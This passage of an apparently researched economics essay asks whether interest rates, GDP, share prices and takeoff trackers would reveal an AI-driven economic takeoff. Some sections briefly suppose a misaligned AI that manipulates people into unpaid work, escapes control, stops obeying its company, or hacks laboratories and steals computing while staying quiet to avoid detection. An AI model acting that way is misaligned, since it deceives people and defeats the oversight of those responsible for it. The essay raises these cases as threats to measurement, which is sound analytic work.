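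Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes another model, in which people save heavily because they are unsure whether a boom will come, and interest rates rise only moderately. These models differ in the sign and size of the effect, so a prediction about interest rates depends on who gains from AI as well as how much it produces.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new goods of the kind Trammell describes could keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people became. The new goods that hold down measured GDP growth could therefore also hold down interest rates, so a takeoff might not show up in either. Rates would also stay flat if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with their neighbours. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise rates.

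### High real yields in 2026

Real interest rates are no longer low. In August 2026, Zhitong Finance, a Chinese financial news service, reported that the yield on 30-year TIPS had passed 3% and that real yields in major economies were the highest in more than ten years. Under the first table's assumptions, investors would demand a rise from 2% to 3% if they came to believe there was a 26% chance of riches or extinction within 30 years.

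But one simpler explanation for higher interest rates is that AI companies have been selling enormous quantities of bonds to pay for data centres, and they compete with governments for the same lenders. An investment strategist quoted in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) said demand for capital was "pushing up rates for everybody globally". The borrowing would raise rates even if the data centres turned out to be useless. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the gap between what AI companies and the government pay to borrow has grown, so the companies' bonds are becoming weaker substitutes for Treasuries, which should weaken the effect.

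A Reuters columnist attributed some of the pressure on bonds to an oil shock related to Iran, but also argued that a long-term surge in productivity was raising interest rates. The 1990s offer some support for this argument, since real rates also rose during that decade's productivity boom, though from a higher starting point, according to Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot. However, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Stephen Miran, while a Federal Reserve governor, argued that tariffs and other fiscal measures were pushing the underlying real rate down.

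### What yields did around AI releases

One way to separate AI from these other influences is to look at the days around AI news. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, 16 of them in 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

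On average, yields fell. At some maturities the decline was more than 0.1 percentage points, and it lasted for about six weeks after the release. Most of it began in the two or three weeks before, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models. Yields on ordinary Treasuries, TIPS and corporate bonds all fell.

Bond prices rise when yields fall. A bond that pays $1,000 in ten years costs about $676 at a yield of 4% and $682 at 3.9%. MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* correctly reports that yields fell but wrongly says that bond prices fell too. Investors were willing to pay more for the same future payment, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predict if investors come to expect either riches or extinction.

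Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often such a decline would occur by chance. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields changed around them. Random dates would be misleading if laboratories time their releases in response to one another, so in a second test Andrews and Farboodi kept the real release dates and shifted the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days.

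They also divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The table gives the probability, corrected for testing many maturities, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect on yields and each test's other assumptions held.

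| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 17 with faster progress than expected | 15 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| 17 with faster progress than expected | 30 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 13 with slower progress than expected | 15 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 13 with slower progress than expected | 30 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

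The declines are concentrated around the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. That makes coincidence less likely, because an unrelated influence would have to affect one group of releases and not the other. The pattern also holds when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any single release, including the GPT-4 launch, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Its direction is the same when they control for economic news or look at each year separately.

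Still, the evidence is only moderately strong. Over the longer window, the overall result could plausibly be due to chance. The shifted-yields test also has to leave out every release after early July 2025. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no clear movement, although Nvidia's value ought to depend on AI progress more directly than any other company's.

Yields also did not rise around releases that showed slower progress than expected, which is puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were good news in other respects. Forecasters raised the probability of human-level AI before 2040 by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other releases. But nearly all of those changes came around releases in 2022 and 2023. The forecast stayed above 95% from autumn 2023 and had little room to rise, so this is at best a partial explanation.

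### From "no" to a cautious "yes"

Andrews and Farboodi first circulated their results in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. The main sample in that version covered releases from 2023 and 2024, including the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's, and had about half as many dates as the 2026 version. The 2026 version moves DeepSeek to a supplementary test, adds a year of releases and uses a regression to separate the effects of releases that came close together.

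The interpretation has changed more than the basic finding. In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi read the lower yields as a sign that investors expected less growth in consumption, a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, or both. Marginal Revolution reported the paper in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title's question "No". The 2026 abstract says that investors "may take seriously the possibility of transformative impacts from AI", and the paper discusses several ways yields could fall while growth expectations rise.

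Both answers are defensible because the title can mean two things. The reaction of government bonds to AI releases suggests that investors think AI matters to the wider economy. It does not show that they expect a takeoff, or even that they expect AI to raise growth.

### Why yields might have fallen

A single change in yields has too many possible causes. With *γ* equal to 2 and precautionary saving included, the formula becomes

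*r* ≈ *ρ* + 2*g* + *p* − 2*v*

A change in the yield alone doesn't show whether investors have revised their expectations of growth, its volatility or the chance of extinction, even before allowing for inflation or default. For example, the real rate falls by 0.1 percentage points if investors cut their forecast of annual growth by 0.05 points, if they lower the yearly chance of extinction by 0.1 points, or if the standard deviation of growth rises from 2% to 3%. It also falls by 0.1 points if they raise their growth forecast by 0.1 points and lower the yearly chance of extinction by 0.3 points.

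In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of probability. Both totals are hard to believe. For the annual chance to fall by 2.9 points, it must have started at 2.9% or more, which would mean at least a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within 30 years. The totals also leave out any news between releases that moved beliefs the other way.

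Investors might expect less consumption if AI displaces many workers. Farboodi suggested this to MIT Sloan but said there was no specific evidence for it.

At maturities of about nine years and above, ordinary Treasury bonds rose more in price than inflation-protected ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. A change in the chance of an extreme outcome cannot fully explain this pattern. Both kinds of bond would be worthless after extinction, so a smaller risk of it should raise both prices by the same proportion. Investors may also have expected AI to lower inflation.

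If interest rates fell because investors became less sure of the long-run growth rate, rates for more distant years should have fallen more, because an error in a growth rate compounds over time. But beyond ten years, the decline was about the same for every year. Andrews and Farboodi therefore think uncertainty played little part, though their test assumes that everyone shares equally in the economy's gains and losses.

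Gains from AI that go to the rich would lower yields even if everyone expected faster growth. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI makes shareholders richer while the people who buy safe bonds expect to have less. In Caballero's model, described earlier, the rich save more of what they gain. Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had risen around the same releases.

The lower yields might also reflect greater confidence that the US government can pay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that tax revenue responds to growth much more than spending does. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if annual productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would have the reverse effect.

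They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would raise the value of federal debt by $1.3 trillion, or 4%, and lower yields by about 0.7 points. (Elsewhere the essay gives a fall of 1.01 points, but a 4% gain fits the lower figure better because the average federal bond has a fairly short life.) Across 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over fifteen days. If better public finances were the only cause, investors would have raised their growth forecast by about 0.013 points per release. In the simple model used by Andrews and Farboodi, a similar decline implies that investors cut their growth forecast by 0.049 points.

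Kung and colleagues warn that Congress might give the extra revenue away, as it did with the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003. Some evidence also goes against their explanation. The price of insurance against a US government default did not change consistently around releases. If Treasuries had become safer compared with company debt, the gap between their yields should have widened around the releases that showed fast progress, but it did not. This evidence is not decisive, because AI news may also make some companies safer.

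Most of the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. The 30-year Treasury yield was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 trading days before it. Around open releases, the yield rose by 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. The average change across all 47 releases was close to zero.

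If this holds up, the puzzle of the large cumulative decline mostly disappears. Björkegren suggests that open models might lead a wider range of companies to borrow and invest, or that investors expect more growth or more danger from them. The rise after open releases is less certain than the fall after closed ones, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. He found no consistent difference by a model's test performance, its country of origin, or whether forecasters then expected general AI sooner. That last division matters most in the newer results from Andrews and Farboodi. Each paper splits a few dozen releases in the way that gives the clearest pattern, and such patterns often weaken with new data.

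### What to look for at the next releases

The explanations predict different changes in other prices and forecasts when a company releases an unexpectedly capable model.

| Explanation | What should accompany lower Treasury yields | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lower expected growth | Lower long-term growth forecasts | No direct data on investors' forecasts |
| Less chance of an extreme outcome | Equal percentage gains for TIPS and ordinary Treasuries of the same length | Ordinary Treasuries gained more |
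| More uncertainty | Larger falls in rates for more distant years | Similar falls beyond ten years |
| Gains that go to the rich | Higher share prices and lower expected wages | No clear change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia |
| Better public finances | Cheaper insurance against a US default | No consistent change |
| Open and closed models differ | Higher yields instead if the model is open | Present in releases up to August 2025 |

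Several of these could happen together. A release might push yields up by raising expected growth, but also push them down by improving the public finances and enriching people who save most of their income. Yields could then stay flat even though investors had changed their expectations substantially.

The difference between open and closed models is the easiest to test, because companies release both kinds often and the test doesn't require measuring anyone's beliefs. It will still take many more releases, because the estimated effects are between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points, and long-term yields often move by more than that in a month for reasons unrelated to AI.

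## When output is not sold and shares no longer secure a claim

GDP and share prices may respond to a takeoff too late or too weakly. They could also stop measuring what they measure today, because a takeoff could weaken the conditions they depend on. GDP depends on people selling things at prices that statisticians can observe, and share prices depend on courts and governments that let shareholders collect a company's profits.

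### AI that a company keeps for itself

A company with a very capable AI might decide not to sell it and instead use it to design chips or build a better AI. Its rivals would then learn less about what the AI could do. A product that nobody buys has no price, so statisticians would have to value it in another way.

The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international accounting rules, classifies AI as a type of software. When a company makes software or does research for its own use, statisticians value it at what it cost to produce. Santiago Calderón and Rassier call this the traditional method for intellectual property that companies make for themselves.

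Suppose a company develops an AI that only its own staff can use. The table shows what it spends and what statisticians record.

| Year | Engineers' wages | Computing | Recorded investment | Engineers whose work the AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 million | $400 million | $1 billion | 1,000 |
| 2 | $600 million | $400 million | $1 billion | 100,000 |
| 3 | $100 million | $600 million | $700 million | 1,000,000 |

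In the second year, a breakthrough makes the company's AI 100 times as useful, but recorded investment stays the same. In the third year, the AI replaces most of the engineers who built it, and recorded investment falls by 30%. GDP also falls unless the engineers find other work.

A good price index could correct this. If statisticians judged that the price of a given amount of AI had fallen by 99% in the second year, they would record a hundredfold increase in real investment. But without sales, they have no market price to work from. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows the price of own-use software falling by only about 1.6% a year between 2019 and 2023.

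Investment in software that companies make for themselves is also small. US companies invested $97 billion in software for their own use in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. That was about 0.3% of GDP, so doubling it in a year would add only about 0.3 percentage points to growth, no matter how capable the software was.

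Counting more kinds of investment makes little difference to measured growth if statisticians still value them at cost. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Toward Economics Statistics On* includes the data companies produce for their own use in its experimental estimates, which raises measured US growth by an average of 0.07 percentage points a year from 2002 to 2024.

The AI's value shows up in GDP once the company uses it to produce more of something it sells. But a company could also profit from its AI without increasing output. If the company used the AI to trade shares and made $10 billion at other investors' expense, it could spend the money on more research, but GDP would not include the $10 billion because trading gains are not production.

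### Production without payment

An AI acting against people's wishes might avoid paying for anything. A reader of Kokotajlo's 2020 post pointed out that payments are traceable, so an AI that wanted to build dangerous nanotechnology might manipulate people into helping without pay. Kokotajlo agreed that such a project might not show up in GDP.

The United Nations' draft accounting rules place volunteers' work outside the production boundary, which separates activities that count towards GDP from those that do not. If volunteers write an online encyclopedia, statisticians count only what its non-profit owner spends on running it. If an AI persuaded people to campaign or write software for free, their work would likewise add nothing to GDP.

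Goods are different, because GDP is supposed to include those that companies make for their own use. But production counts only if a person, company, government or other recognised organisation is responsible for it. For example, GDP includes the output of a fish farm but not the growth of wild fish in international waters. The output of machines controlled by an escaped AI would be more like the growth of wild fish. One participant in the takeoff debates asked whether self-replicating machines that destroyed all life would count as GDP. Under these rules they would not, and neither would Yudkowsky's AI that consumes the solar system.

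Trade among AI systems could make GDP overstate or understate what people gain. Suppose an AI-run company sells $10 billion of chip designs to another, which uses them to make $12 billion of chips. The first company then buys the chips for a new data centre. Investment and GDP rise by $12 billion, but no person has received anything to consume. If the companies kept reinvesting like this, GDP could grow explosively while people became no better off.

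If both AI systems belonged to one company, neither sale would take place, and statisticians would value the data centre at what the company had spent on it. AI systems at different companies could also barter designs for computing time. Statisticians are supposed to estimate the value of barter, but they would first have to find out about it.

### What a share depends on

Shareholders' claim on a company's profits, and their usual right to vote on who runs it, are worth something only if courts enforce them, the government respects them and the company's managers control what it does. A shareholder could lose them, or the ability to sell them, in several ways:

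- **Nationalization:** The government takes over the company and compensates its shareholders. If investors expect $2 trillion in compensation, the shares will be worth about that much in total, even if the AI could produce far more.
- **Seizure:** The government takes the company without paying, and the shares become worthless unless a later government returns it.
- **A closed exchange:** Shareholders keep their rights, but the public no longer sees a market price.
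- **Loss of control to the AI:** The directors still meet and the list of shareholders is unchanged, but the AI no longer follows instructions. The shares may keep their price until investors find out.

Even a modest risk that shareholders will lose their claim can keep good news about growth from showing up in share prices. In the valuation formula used earlier, a yearly chance of losing everything has roughly the same effect as adding that probability to the discount rate. If investors raise their forecast of annual profit growth by two percentage points but also come to expect a 2% chance each year that the government will seize the company, the two changes roughly cancel out.

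### Bond and share markets in 1914

The First World War is a useful test of whether markets anticipate political disasters, because investors had long known that a major war would be ruinous. *Political Risk and the International Bond Market* (Ferguson, 2005) quotes an 1885 warning in *The Economist* that war would lower European government bond prices and could bankrupt Russia. In 1899, the financier Ivan Bloch predicted that securities would lose 25% to 50% of their value as soon as war broke out.

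Yet Ferguson (2008) shows in *Earning from History?* that bond prices hardly moved until days before the war. The table gives yields just before the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 and in the last two weeks of July.

| Government bond | 26 June | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3.33% | 3.33% | 3.55% |
| France | 3.59% | 3.69% | 3.64% |
| Russia | 4.13% | 4.13% | 4.24% |
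| Germany | 3.90% | 3.95% | 4.11% |
| Austria | 4.71% | 5.00% | 5.13% |

Only Austrian yields had risen much by 24 July. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

The bond market gave almost no warning of the war, but this does not prove that investors were careless. If they thought there was a 2% chance of a war that would cut bond prices by 25%, prices should have fallen by only 0.5%. Ferguson argues that historians have made the war look more predictable than it was, and that people at the time had no good way to estimate its probability.

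Investors in the 1930s remembered what a European war could do, and they anticipated the next one better than investors had in 1914. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in 1933, and French bonds followed in 1935. A takeoff is more like 1914 in this respect, since investors have never lived through one.

In 1914, prices also disappeared just when they would have been most informative. By 30 July, every major exchange in continental Europe had closed. The next morning, the US Treasury secretary sent word that the New York Stock Exchange should close too, and its governors agreed less than 15 minutes before trading was due to start. It did not reopen for shares until 12 December, according to *What Happened to Liquidity When World War I Shut the NYSE?* (Silber, 2003).

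From 12 August, investors could trade through the exchange's clearing house, but not below the closing prices of 30 July. Anyone who wanted to sell for less had to go to the brokers who gathered in New Street, behind the exchange. The exchange persuaded the leading newspapers not to publish New Street's prices, but the *Morning Telegraph*, which mostly covered theatre and horse racing, printed them.

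Silber found that New Street's prices averaged about 2.5% below the 30 July level in September and almost 9% below it in late October. The official minimum prices did not reflect this decline. Ferguson thinks the closures probably prevented a crash on the scale of 1929. The fall on New Street was much smaller than that, but its prices are not enough to establish whether he is right, because few shares traded there and the surviving records begin on 25 August, after the worst of the panic.

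### Russian bonds after 1917

After the Russian Revolution, some prices survived even though the government had cancelled the claims behind them. On 8 February 1918, the Soviet government repudiated all the debts of the tsars. The next day, a typical Russian bond still traded in Paris at 55% of its face value, according to Oosterlinck (2004), in *Why Do Investors Still Hope?*. It never fell below 45% in the following two years, and in October 1919 it reached 62.5%. (Ferguson gives a price below 45% at the time of the default, perhaps because the war had stopped traders from evening out prices between London and Paris.)

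Investors in Russian bonds hoped that someone else would pay. The Soviets might lose the civil war, or new countries such as Poland might take on part of the debt. The French government might also compensate its citizens, since it had encouraged them to buy the bonds and in the 1860s had repaid about half of what French investors lost on Mexican bonds. But by the 1930s, the Russian bonds were almost worthless.

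The high price may have been reasonable, since these rescues were possible when investors bought the bonds. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Oosterlinck and Landon-Lane, 2006) concluded that the price mostly reflected extreme events that investors expected but that never happened. The price was also less reliable than it looked, because trading almost stopped for months at a time.

Russian bonds kept their value in Paris because France still had a working exchange and a government that might pay. Shares in an AI company might likewise keep some value after a government seized the company, if investors hoped for compensation. Investors would have much less reason to hope if an AI took control of the whole world.

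Share prices have sometimes fallen before a stock market closed. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997) summarizes research by William Goetzmann and Philippe Jorion on 39 countries. Markets that disappeared had fallen by 27% in the year before they closed, while those that closed but later recovered had fallen by 16%. But falls of this size also happen in markets that stay open, so a fall alone would not show that shareholders were about to lose their claim.

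The same research suggests that investors may underestimate this risk if they rely on American history. US share prices rose by 4.73% a year after inflation over most of the 20th century, compared with a median of 1.5% in the other countries. American shareholders as a group never lost everything to war or revolution, unlike shareholders in some other countries.

### Prices that governments set

GDP can become less meaningful even while courts and companies work normally. During the Second World War, the US government capped the prices of most consumer goods, rationed many of them and became the main buyer of industrial output. Of the three major conflicts Ferguson compares, this war had the most positive effect on American output, but that output is hard to measure because many prices no longer reflected what buyers would freely have paid.

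Suppose spending on clothes rises by 20% and the official price index, held down by price controls, rises by 5%. Statisticians then record real growth of 14%. If manufacturers have also used thinner cloth and some customers have paid more than the legal price, the true price increase might be 12%, and real growth only 7%. Bombers raise a different problem, because their price depended on what the government agreed to pay and no household would have bought one.

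Price controls affected financial markets too. Ferguson attributes the wartime fall in long-term British interest rates to government controls and describes American rates as artificially low. If a government took over the largest data centres during a takeoff, it could set the price of computing and hold down the interest rate on its debt, so GDP and bond yields would partly reflect the government's decisions.

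### Why most large projects still leave purchases behind

The main reply to these arguments is that physical production needs energy, materials and equipment. An AI that does not own mines, power stations and factories usually has to buy these inputs. Suppose a company secretly builds a million robots for its own use, each with $20,000 of American-made parts. It sells nothing, but its suppliers receive $20 billion. Secret AI research also requires chips and electricity, which is why Korinek and McKelvey could estimate the size of the AI economy from the power its data centres use.

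This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build an enormous robot industry without affecting GDP. It is less convincing for a small project with large consequences. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of one year's US output at the time. It bought huge amounts of equipment and electricity, but nobody could have detected it from GDP figures.

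The reply also fails if the AI runs on equipment already paid for. A better algorithm could make an existing data centre far more capable without any new chips. Buying the equipment would have raised GDP years earlier and looked like part of an ordinary investment boom.

An AI might gain power with hardly any production, by hacking into a laboratory, stealing computing time or persuading officials to give it authority. One commenter imagined an AI that could either earn a large share of world income and buy what it needed, or stay quiet while it broke into laboratory equipment. GDP would rise sharply only if the AI thought earning money was faster or safer.

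Once an AI had taken control, it could run mines, power stations and factories without paying anyone. Any purchases that could have warned people would have come earlier, while it still depended on human suppliers.

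## How a break from trend is detected, and which measures move first

Anyone watching for a takeoff has to choose which economic figures to watch and, because those figures go up and down in ordinary times, how large a change counts as a break. William Nordhaus proposed a list of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), where he used "singularity" for the point at which progress in information technology makes economic growth rise rapidly. He tentatively concluded that it was not near.

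### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, growth keeps rising if machines can replace people easily enough, much as in the *AK* argument. He looked for six signs of this in US data. The results in the table come from his 2017 draft of the article, which used data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machines substitute easily for labour (an elasticity above 1) | Estimates close to 1 | Ambiguous |
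| Productivity growth rises | A peak in the 1950s and much slower growth since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | A rise of almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | A slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets become a larger share of all capital | A slow rise | Positive |
| Productivity accelerates in industries that only use information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

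The last test is for unmeasured progress. If statisticians had missed improvements in the computers that other industries buy, those industries would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs.

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when about 80% of national income goes to the owners of capital. He extrapolated the recent rise in the capital share and got a date of about 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach that level.

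These dates depend heavily on the assumption that machines improve at a steady pace. In his simulation, the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises with the fifth root of effective capital per worker, which is the quantity of machines per worker, adjusted for quality. Raising the capital share from 40% to 80% multiplies that ratio by six, so effective capital per worker must grow almost 8,000-fold (6⁵). That takes 73 years at 13% a year, but only 13 years if it doubles annually. A straight line through data from 2000 to 2015 cannot show which growth rate will occur.

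One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity. Based on economic arguments alone, the participant put the chance of one by 2100 at probably below 50%. But the participant also thought Nordhaus relied on a small amount of short-term data and a very opinionated model of technological change.

### The Stanford tracker

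Nordhaus hoped that economists would use his tests to keep a running scoreboard. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now does something similar every month with 12 US indicators. The tracker was originally called the Takeoff Tracker and is now the Transformation Tracker.

The team kept three of Nordhaus's signs: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. They dropped the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to make, and hidden productivity growth because nobody regularly measures it. They also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move in either direction. In the earlier example of robots that build robots, a design that raises each robot's annual output from two robots to five lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.2. The team added output growth, real interest rates, energy use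 and some measures of how much income goes to capital along a supply chain.

They test each indicator in five steps:

1. They convert every share *s* to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which can take any value, as a growth rate can.
2. They fit a straight trend to the data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and estimate how long departures from the trend tend to last.
3. They simulate many artificial histories with the same properties and fit a new trend to each one, to allow for uncertainty about the true trend.
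4. They simulate what could have happened after 2019 if the indicator had varied around its 2010 trend level.
5. They compare the indicator's latest one-year average with the one-year averages in the simulations.

A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a takeoff. A value from the 80th up to the 95th percentile counts as mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th percentile as contradictory evidence. Everything else is neutral. The June 2026 copy gave these results:

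| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral (7) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; real interest rates; primary energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild (3) | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
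| Strong (2) | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business assets |

The 1 July version reclassified real interest rates from neutral to mild, bringing the count to six neutral, four mild and two strong. The accompanying note still described rates as high but not clearly outside their historical range. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation in either version.

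The fourth step sets a lower bar for "strong evidence" than the term suggests, because an indicator can qualify without any change in its trend. Suppose a share was 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since, reaching 44.8% in 2026. If the 95th percentile of the simulations is 43%, the share counts as strong evidence. The team chose this rule because they consider the persistence of a trend to be evidence too. But both of the "strong" indicators are shares that have continued a rise that began before 2019. They are consistent with a slow approach to a takeoff, and neither shows a break from trend.

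### Why the capital share can rise without a takeoff

If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, so a takeoff could eventually push the capital share towards 100%. But many other things can raise it by a few points. Nordhaus counted all income except employees' pay as capital income, so his measure included depreciation, mineral royalties and self-employed people's earnings. If an employee on $60,000 a year leaves to do the same job as a self-employed contractor, that measure moves $60,000 from labour to capital income without any new machine. Measures that cover the whole economy also include the rental value of owner-occupied homes. Some economists attribute much of the rise in the capital share to housing or measurement errors.

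Weaker competition also raises the capital share of income. Suppose a company has $100 million in revenue, pays $60 million in wages and buys nothing from other companies. If its main rival closes and it raises its prices by 10% without losing customers, the capital share of its income rises from 40% to about 45%.

The capital share could also stay flat or fall early in a takeoff. In the Jones–Tonetti model, when machines get better at tasks they already do, the share of spending on those tasks falls, because the tasks people still do become the bottleneck. The capital share rises only if machines also take over enough new tasks.

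How fast capital's share of income rises is more informative than whether it rises. At Nordhaus's rate of about 0.5 percentage points a year, the share would take about 80 years to go from 40% to 80%. Doing so in ten years would require four points a year, which housing or weaker competition could hardly explain.

The tracker's supply-chain measures come closer to measuring whether machines can reproduce themselves. They add up the share of a product's price that goes to capital at each stage of its supply chain. Suppose a robot costs $100. Its maker pays $30 in wages, keeps $20 and spends $50 on parts, and the parts supplier pays $10 in wages and keeps $40. Capital receives $60 of the $100, a share of 60%. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any paid human work. For electronics, the share has been flat or has fallen slightly.

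### The cost of waiting for a one-year average

Averaging growth over a year keeps one odd quarter from causing a false alarm, but it also hides part of any real change. If growth jumps from 2% to 30% a year, the one-year average after one quarter at the new rate is (2 + 2 + 2 + 30)/4, or 9%.

A jump that large would still trigger the alarm immediately. Suppose one-year averages normally vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which puts the 80th percentile at 3.3% and the 95th at 4.5%. Without other variation, the tracker's rules would give the following results.

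| Growth jumps from 2% to | After one quarter | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9%, strong | 16%, strong | 23%, strong | 30%, strong |
| 6% | 3%, neutral | 4%, mild | 5%, strong | 6%, strong |
| 4% | 2.5%, neutral | 3%, neutral | 3.5%, mild | 4%, mild |

The average is therefore a bigger drawback when the acceleration is modest, since detection then comes half a year or more after the change, plus the usual publication delay. In a sudden takeoff, the main problem is that the average greatly understates how fast the economy is growing.

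### False alarms and missed breaks

By design, an indicator that has not moved from its 2010 level will exceed the 95th percentile, and so count as strong evidence, about 5% of the time. If 12 such indicators were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one counting as strong evidence. On average, 2.4 of them would count as at least mild evidence. In July, six of the 12 did, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The result is less unusual than that figure suggests, because the indicators overlap (two of them measure software) and the test assumes a flat trend, which makes any share that was already rising more likely to count as evidence.

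Statistical tests also don't identify why an indicator has moved. By mid-2021, US output was about 12% higher than a year earlier because the economy was recovering from pandemic closures. Under the tracker's rules, that growth would probably have counted as strong evidence of a takeoff.

The opposite mistake is to miss a break that has happened. Suppose growth permanently doubles from 2% to 4% and one-year averages vary as much as before. In any given year, the average then has only a 38% chance of exceeding 4.5%, the threshold for strong evidence. Raising the threshold to the 99th percentile would cut false alarms from 5% of years to 1%, but also cut the chance of detecting the faster growth to 16%.

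Comparing industries can help with both problems, because a recession or recovery affects many of them at once. Soto and colleagues compare labour productivity in industries that are highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. If exposed industries produce 30% of output and their productivity growth rises by two percentage points, the gap between the two groups widens by two points, while growth in the whole economy rises by only 0.6 points, which is easy to miss. So far productivity seems to have grown faster in the exposed industries, but the difference has been fairly stable over time. Even a wider gap would not prove that AI was the cause, since these industries might have pulled ahead without it.

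Employment of young workers may change before productivity does. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 companies to track employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations is still growing, by 1.1% a year. The cause is disputed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but the changes at individual companies were unrelated to whether the company encouraged its staff to use AI.

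### The order in a slow takeoff

Soto and colleagues expect AI to follow the sequence of earlier general-purpose technologies, in which capabilities improve and costs fall first, companies then invest and adopt the technology, and productivity and employment change last. They place the US economy in mid-2026 in a "buildout phase".

In a slow takeoff, test scores would rise first. Companies would then build data centres, which would appear in the Census Bureau's monthly construction figures before the buildings were full of computers. Computer spending, computing capacity and electricity use would rise next. AI revenue would grow as customers found uses for the new capacity, and productivity would rise in the industries most exposed to AI before it rose across the economy. Data-centre construction could raise GDP before productivity rose.

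A change at one stage doesn't guarantee a change at the next. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. An increase shows that it is technically possible for AI to do longer tasks. But Soto and colleagues point out that a company also has to pay to fit the AI into its systems and for each use. They suggest watching the price of memory chips, which could keep AI expensive even as models improve. If companies kept spending more while fewer new data centres were built, that could be an early sign of a supply shortage.

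The table gives recent values for the main measures. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its chart in May.

| Measure | When figures arrive | What it misses | Recent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Days to months after a test | Costs, and models that nobody outside the company can test | METR: tasks of at least 16 hours |
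| Computing capacity | Months after the end of the year | Better algorithms | Korinek and McKelvey: up 214% in the US in 2025 |
| AI revenue | Weeks after each quarter, for listed companies | Falling prices, and AI that a company uses itself | Anthropic's prospectus: $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Electricity use | About two months after each month | More efficient chips and algorithms | Stanford Digital Economy Lab: growth in generation slightly above its historical average |
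| Investment | About a month after each quarter | Whether the equipment proves useful | Boston 25 News: information equipment growing at a 37.4% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Productivity | More than a month after each quarter | Gains during reorganization, and some quality improvements | Stanford Digital Economy Lab: no break from recent levels |
| GDP | About a month after each quarter | Anything that nobody sells | Boston 25 News: 3.4% annual growth in the third quarter of 2026 |

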